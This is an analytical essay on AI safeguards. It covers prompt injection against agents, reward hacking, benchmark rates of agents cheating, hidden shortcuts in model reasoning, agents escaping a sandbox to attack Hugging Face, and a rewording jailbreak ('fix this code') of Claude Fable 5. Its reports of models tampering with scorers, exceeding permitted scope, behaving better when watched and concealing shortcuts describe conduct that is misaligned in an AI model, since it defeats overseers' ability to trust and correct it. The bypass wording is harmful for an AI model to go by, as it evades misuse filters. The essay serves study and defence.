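One reply is that an agent doesn't need the same permissions for every task. The manager's assistant has to read strangers' emails to summarise her inbox, but it doesn't have to send anything. When it announces her holiday, it has to send emails, but it can find her regular collaborators in her calendar without reading strangers' emails. It needs all its permissions at once only when it answers a stranger using private information. If four of its 40 daily tasks are like this, the manager could check four drafts carefully instead of approving 40 actions by habit.

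Permissions can also change during a task. In Meta's example, an agent uses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be permanent because text from a malicious website may still be in the session.

David C recommends a similar rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The manager wouldn't let a stranger search her inbox, so her assistant shouldn't be able to search it after reading a stranger's email.

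These rules work only if the software sets permissions based on the user's request before the model reads any outside text. If the model could grant itself permission to send email halfway through a task, an attacker could write a message telling it to do so. Fixed permissions also make attacks easier to notice. If the assistant tries to send an email while summarising the inbox, the software can refuse and alert someone. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed actions like this one may reveal an attack early.

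Varying the permissions helps less when the request is vague. OpenAI advises users against prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for malicious content to influence the agent. Such a prompt also gives the software no basis for withholding any permission. Yet OpenAI's long-term goal is an agent that people can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, and people often give colleagues open-ended jobs, to which the objection still applies.

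### Whether developers expect a solution

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, much like online scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also said the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees "challenging". Nolan (2025) reported that the statement raised doubts about whether agents could ever safely use the open web, in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Meta also calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all language models. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

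OpenAI tries to find attacks on Atlas before criminals do. It trained a language model to attack Atlas by trial and error. The attacking model proposes an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, and revises the injection several times before making a final attempt. Some of the resulting attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trains Atlas to resist the attacks that work and improves the safeguards around it. OpenAI has an advantage in this search because outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, but they may still think of attacks that OpenAI's model misses.

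Anthropic's results are more encouraging. The Decoder reported that none of the attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, and suggested that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers. Anthropic still describes preventing prompt injection as one of its highest priorities and says it is investing in more adaptive tests. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3 percent by the rule of three, and attackers won't choose at random. Opus 5's result is compatible with OpenAI's prediction, because stopping every attack in a test doesn't rule out that an untested one will succeed.

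OpenAI recommends that users give Atlas specific tasks, review its confirmation requests carefully, and keep it logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account. If a user logs the agent out of her email before it visits unfamiliar websites, a malicious page can't use it to read her inbox, even if the agent follows every instruction on the page.

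## Whether an AI system under training pressure counts as an adversary

Whoever writes a malicious web page wants the agent to fail. Training can put similar pressure on the measure that scores an AI system, even if everyone involved is honest. The result is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

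### Training against a flawed measure

Suppose the hospital's supplier wants the summariser to write better summaries. Clinicians can't grade millions of them, so they grade a few thousand, and the supplier trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their grades. The summariser then writes new summaries and the reward model scores them. After each batch, the training software adjusts the summariser's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

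Suppose also that the clinicians preferred summaries with a clear dose, and the reward model learned to give the highest score to any summary that states one, even if the notes never mention it. At first the summariser invents a dose in one summary in 1,000, so the reward model's scores match the clinicians' judgments 99.9 percent of the time. But invented doses score well, so training makes them more common, and the reward model becomes less accurate even though the model itself hasn't changed.

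Nobody in this example chooses inputs to make the reward model fail, so the environment is benign if judged by intent. But training favours summaries that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. The reward model's past accuracy therefore no longer predicts its future accuracy, as happens when an attacker searches for failing inputs. Training pressure is narrower than an attacker's search because it favours only errors that raise the score. If the reward model sometimes undervalues a good summary, training doesn't push the system towards more such cases.

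### FAR.AI's argument

FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this problem threatens many plans for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. The argument has four steps.

1. Most alignment plans use helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check a main system.
2. The helpers have flaws that an adversary with moderate resources could exploit.
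3. If training rewards the main system for getting a high score from a helper, it will tend to find those flaws.
4. A helper that is right on average may therefore still train the main system to do the wrong thing.

For the second step, FAR.AI wrote that it knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its most striking evidence came from the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent for the Go program KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected programs designed to withstand opponents to be unusually hard to exploit.

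The Go result also partly supports the third step, because training produced the winning strategy. But the researchers trained that opponent specifically to beat KataGo. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters, usually searches for flaws in a reward model less thoroughly, and FAR.AI itself calls it "relatively stupid". In the hospital example, training can reinforce invented doses only because the summariser already writes some. A flaw that a dedicated attacker could find may therefore never come up in training.

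The risk of exploitation also depends on how the developer uses the helper. FAR.AI judged the risk to be high when the main system trains on a reward model's scores, and low to medium when the main system only imitates human examples, because fooling a helper then brings no reward. It gave the same low-to-medium rating to tools that only audit a model. Even these tools come under some pressure, because a developer who keeps changing the training settings until an audit goes well is selecting for models that pass the audit.

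FAR.AI estimated only a 20 percent chance that anyone would make AI systems robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploitation before AI transforms society. It therefore preferred to look for training methods that still work when the helper AI systems have flaws.

### Limits on training and fresh feedback

Critics of the article replied that a reward model only has to be mostly right about the answers the model in training currently writes, not right about every possible answer. Two common features of training help with this.

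One is a penalty for moving far from the original model. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before this stage of training, π(y) its probability afterwards, and r(y) the reward model's score. Training then seeks the highest average value of

r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best achievable result makes π(y) proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose one summary in 1,000 contains an invented dose before training, and these summaries score two points more than the others, which all get the same score. Training raises their share to 0.7 percent if β is 1, 5 percent if β is 0.5, and 96 percent if β is 0.2. A strong penalty can therefore keep a flaw rare, but it limits improvements just as much. If one summary in 1,000 were instead outstanding and had the same two-point advantage, a β of 1 would also limit the share of outstanding summaries to 0.7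 percent.

The other feature is fresh human feedback. As training starts to exploit a flaw in the reward model, examples appear among the answers that people grade, and the developer can use those grades to correct the model. Suppose the share of summaries with an invented dose starts at 0.1 percent and doubles with each round of training, and clinicians check 200 summaries a round. By the fourth round, when the share is 0.8 percent, they have a 95 percent chance of having seen at least one. If they recognise only one invented dose in 20, their chance of having caught one doesn't reach 95 percent until the ninth round, when about a quarter of all summaries contain one.

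On this view, the main drawback of a less robust reward model is that the developer needs more human grading. The critics added that larger models have tended to need less feedback to learn a task, and that some methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

Defenders of FAR.AI's argument accepted that both features help, but doubted that they would be enough for models that have to outperform people. Drawing out an ability a model already has may take little training, but teaching it a new one could take so much that developers can't collect human grades fast enough. A penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking might also prevent the model from learning the new ability. Defenders also noted that image classifiers and language models remain vulnerable even after developers train them on attacks, and argued that occasional corrections are unlikely to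 do better. The two sides disagree largely about how many corrections a reward model needs, which neither had measured.

The critics also thought that a model that exploits its reward model would usually just be a worse product, so its developer would have a commercial reason to fix it. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update supports this, although users had to expose the fault first. Later evidence casts some doubt on the general claim. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

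### Whether training is "thinking back"

A related dispute is about how alignment researchers should think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, calls for a security mindset, which means looking for ways a design could break and not trusting it merely because it has worked so far.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in 2023 that computer security is a poor model for training AIs to have good values. Security engineers face people who study their defences, whereas the laws that govern training are not "thinking back". Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would think back, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate, but he thought developers had made great progress in avoiding misalignment. He cited experiments in which more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) made the language model RoBERTa rely less on superficial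 shortcuts and more on the linguistic rules that the examples were meant to teach.

A critic of Pope agreed that training has no intent to trick anyone, but replied that it searches for a program that scores well. The critic argued that if most ways of scoring lead to a misaligned AI, developers need a security mindset when they choose what to reward, even before there is an AI that could work against them. Pope was less worried about small errors in the scoring because he expected large pretrained models to infer much of what developers don't specify.

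Pope's distinction is useful because the two situations call for different precautions. Gradient descent doesn't change in response to being audited, so a developer can learn a lot by checking fresh samples throughout training, but a misaligned AI might behave well during those checks. Even without hostile intent, a search for high scores is enough to make the reward model's original accuracy figure too outdated to rely on.

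### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

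| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance, which suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable. The test doesn't show what the more successful developers did differently.

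The rates are weak evidence of intent. The agent that deleted the file may have ignored the other team's needs or failed to check them, and both would count as cheating. A low rate is also ambiguous if the model behaves better when it knows that someone is testing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt also stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered one environment designed to tempt the model, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

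The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it examined in cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The institute had not prompted any model to cheat, and it counted an action as cheating if the action broke an explicit rule or went beyond the permitted scope. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

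Some of these models were evidently aware of the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when researchers later asked the models about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time. These findings are stronger evidence than Gray Swan's rates that some cheating isn't a misunderstanding. They still don't show that a model has a lasting aim of its own, and the institute cautioned that cheating need not involve a human-like intention to deceive. The institute thought the behaviour depended heavily on a model's training as well as its capability.

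Context can greatly change how often a model cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, while 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted cheated. Cheating, or at least seeing it succeed, also affected later work. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had not seen one. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a developer who changes the incentives or lets agents share their work needs to measure it again.

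An AI system's cheating may target an outsider. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Because the test assigned them hacking tasks, they may not behave this way in other jobs. But Hugging Face still had to defend itself against an attack, so its environment was not benign, even though the agents' intent was uncertain.

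### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Training can also make reward hacking harder to see. Google examined a training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its score. A model trained this way can lose points for mentioning a shortcut, and it can avoid losing them by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with it became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

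A developer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run whose scoring ignored the reasoning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. That comparison covers only what the model wrote, so the rise in suspicious solutions may have had another cause.

Training can produce this result without any intent to conceal on the model's part. If reasoning that mentions a shortcut scores worse than reasoning that doesn't, gradient descent will make the mentions rarer, just as it made invented doses more common in the hospital example. The result is also consistent with deliberate concealment, because the text would look much the same.

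## What "adequate" means: the dispute over Claude Fable 5

Someone has to decide how much failure to accept from a safeguard, whether it fails under training pressure or under attack. Under Premise 5, that amount depends on how much harm a failure does. In June 2026 the US government, Anthropic and a well-known security specialist considered the same method of bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards. They agreed on roughly what the model had done but disagreed about whether that made the safeguards inadequate.

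### Four standards

People who call a safeguard adequate may have any of four standards in mind.

| Standard | What shows that a safeguard falls short | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass exists | One working bypass, however trivial | Learned safeguards are unlikely ever to meet it |
| No universal jailbreak has been found | One universal jailbreak | The result depends on how hard people have looked |
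| A bypass adds nothing beyond other available tools | Help that attackers couldn't get elsewhere | It gets easier to meet as other tools become more dangerous |
| Expected harm is below a set level | An estimate above that level | Nobody has good figures for the estimate |

The same system can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a user finds a wording that gets a chatbot to state a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the same dose is printed on the packet. A bypass exists, but it isn't universal, gives the user no new information, and does almost no harm. Now suppose an equally narrow trick produces an unpublished recipe for an undetectable poison. This bypass isn't universal either, but few people would call the safeguard adequate.

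### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it gave a small group of cyberdefence organisations access to Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through distillation. When they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

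Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to do something it had refused to do by rewording the request. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when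 they asked it to "fix this code". Through several manual steps, the researchers turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing any details of the threat.

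That evening the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The department exempted certain trusted users of Mythos on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. That is a static result, so it doesn't show how long an adaptive attacker would need to find another wording.

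### The government's account

The government did not publish its order or its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The letter also cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

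Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a congressional committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

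Other officials gave more specific reasons anonymously. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fox Business also reported that the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, Tom's Hardware reported. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

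These explanations imply different standards. If the technique really unlocked all of the model's hacking abilities, Fable's safeguards failed on both universality and added capability. Kessler's evaluation of risk sounds more like a judgement about expected harm. Anthropic argued that the government was treating one narrow bypass as grounds for a recall, a standard that would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied it to every company.

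The government can't have required that no bypass exist, though, because it let Fable return with a classifier that still misses some cases. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments Anthropic had made in return, all about how it finds and handles problems: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the option of restoring the controls.

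That fits a standard of expected harm, but officials gave no estimate of the harm and no limit for it, so another developer can't tell from the case what would have been enough.

The testing record makes the decision harder to interpret. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. Both statements come from Anthropic's side, and even if they are accurate, strong safeguards can be inadequate if a single failure would be bad enough.

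### Whether the bypass added anything

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* relied on two standards. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and that the bypasses reported to the company gave attackers no help that only a Mythos-class model could provide. Anthropic later tested the second claim on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

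These tests are good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. By Moussouris's account, the researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, and weak models can find easy flaws as well as strong ones can. The same request might also get Fable to repair a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find, which would reveal the flaw to an attacker. Testing the technique on such flaws would settle the question, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris described such a test.

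Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, concluded that the technique as Moussouris described it did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, which is to autonomously find several flaws and combine them into an attack. That contradicts the claim that the technique opened the model's full abilities, though Kahn also relied on that description.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the technique was a bypass at all. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she called this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. She argued that developers couldn't remove this ability without making a model worse at repairing code. She expected many foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't reach, to match Fable within months. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter urging the government to lift the controls.

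Moussouris is convincing about the value of this work, but the safeguard did fail. Fable refused one request and then provided much of the same information when the researchers reworded it. As Kahn notes, the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws. Moussouris makes a better case that the failure did little harm and that preventing it would hurt defenders than that there was no failure.

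She also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Anthropic did block the specific technique, but the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, the kind of drawback she had predicted.

### The safety margin

Fable had refused the researchers' first request because Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers harmless. It calls these the "safety margin".

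Anthropic sorts requests related to hacking into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of many security professionals' work but can do great harm. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign uses include debugging and fixing simple flaws. The classifiers are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

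Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100, and all seriously harmful requests score at least 70. If the filter blocks everything from 70 up, an attacker who finds a wording that lowers the score by 10 points can get a harmful request through. If it blocks everything from 50 up, leaving a 20-point margin, the same trick works only on requests that scored 50 to 59, none of which is seriously harmful. To get a seriously harmful request through, the attacker has to lower its score by more than 20 points. Some attackers will manage that, so the margin makes a serious jailbreak harder to find but doesn't rule one out.

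Anthropic uses the margin to separate minor jailbreaks from serious ones. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filter blocks only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak is less serious than a universal one because it unlocks only one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, to be minor.

A large margin also creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks, because the filter refuses more harmless requests that someone can then get answered by rewording them. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without any bypass, according to Anthropic, so nobody could have reported that as a jailbreak. If regulators required that no bypass exist, a developer could improve its record by blocking fewer requests, which would make the model no safer and slightly easier for attackers to use.

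### A scale for jailbreaks

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

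- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The reviewers add up the scores to get a level, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If every point on an axis also multiplied the risk by a fixed factor, adding points would be the same as multiplying those factors. With a factor of three, two extra points would make a jailbreak nine times as serious. The scale would then roughly measure expected harm without requiring anyone to guess how many attackers there are.

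A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have counted as serious then, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner can detect Log4Shell today, so the same jailbreak would now be CJS-0, even though the model's answer would be identical.

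Comparing a jailbreak with today's tools is a sensible way to decide how urgently to fix it. But jailbreak ratings, like estimates of the marginal risk of open-weight releases, will fall as other models become more dangerous, even if the total danger is rising.

Reviewers can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. This matters for narrow jailbreaks, because a technique that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth. If that flaw were new, critical and present in software used worldwide, the calculated level could be far too low.

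According to Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique added no capability, so it would be rated CJS-0 even though anyone can type "fix this code". If it unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, it would score highly for both capability gain and breadth, and its discoverability is now as high as it can be. The scale therefore can't settle the dispute, but it narrows most of it to whether the technique adds capability, which others can test by running the same tasks on several models.

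The companies writing the scale have a stake in the results, so it matters who does the scoring. Anthropic drafted the scale after a dispute that it would have won under its own scoring. It had recently filed to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models could interfere with that plan. Amazon reported the technique and is helping to write the scale, but it has also invested billions in Anthropic. Scores from an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute would be more convincing.

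### What honest users pay

Honest users pay for a safety margin whenever the filter blocks them by mistake. Let p be the share of requests that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the filter catches, and f the share of honest requests that it blocks. For each attack caught, the number of honest requests blocked is

(1 − p) · f / (p · d).

Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 99 percent of attacks and blocks 1 percent of honest requests. Among 100,000 requests, it will block about 1,000 honest ones and catch 0.99 attacks on average. That is about 1,010 honest requests blocked for each attack caught. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

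| Attacks among requests | Attacks caught | Honest requests blocked | Honest requests blocked per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1% | 1,010 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 1% | 1,001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 10 |

Catching more attacks cuts the share that get through from one in 100 to one in 1,000, but it barely changes the burden on honest users. Lowering the rate of mistaken refusals reduces that burden much more. At the 0.05 percent refusal rate of Anthropic's newest weapons filter, the first row's 1,010 would fall to about 50.

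Whether 1,010 is too many depends on what the filter prevents. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $2 of someone's time, catching one attack costs about $2,000. That is worth paying to stop an attack that would have shut down a hospital's computers, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from another model a minute later, because then the filter has prevented almost no harm. Most of the disagreement about Amazon's technique is over which of these cases it resembles.

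Because Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, false positives do less harm to legitimate users. A programmer whose debugging question triggers the filter still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. When the filter catches an attacker's request, the attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 would provide, which is already available to anyone.

Suspending the model is the extreme case of the same trade-off. It stops every attack through Fable, but at a rate of one attack per 100,000 requests, it also blocks 99,999 honest requests for each attack. For 19 days, everyone who depended on Fable had to use something else, and so did any attackers. The suspension was worth it only if Fable would have given those attackers much more help than the models they could still use.

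### Changing the users instead of the model

The high-risk category is the hardest for a filter because honest professionals and criminals make the same requests. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, needs working exploits just as a criminal does. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission, and the text of a request can't reliably show either. Anthropic therefore expects Fable to block such requests until Anthropic has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

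Anthropic leaves Mythos as it is and chooses who can use it. If vetting reduces attacks to one request in ten million, the filter from the first row of the table would block about 101,000 honest requests for each attack it caught. The actual number would be higher, because much of security professionals' daily work is the kind the filter is designed to stop. If the filter blocked half of their requests, the number would be about five million. Removing the filter is sensible for these users, though it would be reckless for the public.

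The government followed similar reasoning when it brought the models back. It allowed Mythos to return first, to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, even though Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, according to Bove. Sobhan reports that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

The vetting of users also has to be adequate, because a stolen login could do more harm on a model with few filters. Amazon's bypass doesn't explain why the government also restricted Mythos, since Anthropic has already removed the safeguards that Mythos's users would otherwise have to bypass. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests that officials restricted Mythos because they feared China might have gained access to it. If so, they had two threat models in mind, and a better classifier on Fable would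 have addressed only one.

Vetting also shuts out honest people. A freelance security researcher or a small hospital may need Mythos as much as a large company does but find it harder to qualify. The original order was a particularly blunt form of vetting because it used nationality as the test of trust, and its exemption of 26 June had to allow for the partners' own foreign employees.

A developer can also remove only some of the safeguards for particular users. At launch, Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards still in place. Someone who stole one of their logins would avoid the biology and chemistry safeguards but would still have to get past the hacking filters.

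### The pause in November

By November 2026, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

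In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepted that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but argued that the right choices can make them very small. This position rules out requiring that no bypass exist and is closest to a standard of expected harm. Under that standard, a filter that works as well as before can become inadequate if the model becomes more dangerous. If ten serious jailbreaks a year were tolerable for one model, and each would do five times as much damage with its successor, the filter could let through only two a year to keep the expected harm the same.

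Anthropic also couldn't defend a successor the way it defended Fable in June. When a newly released model can do more than any other, a jailbreak that unlocks its new abilities gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.
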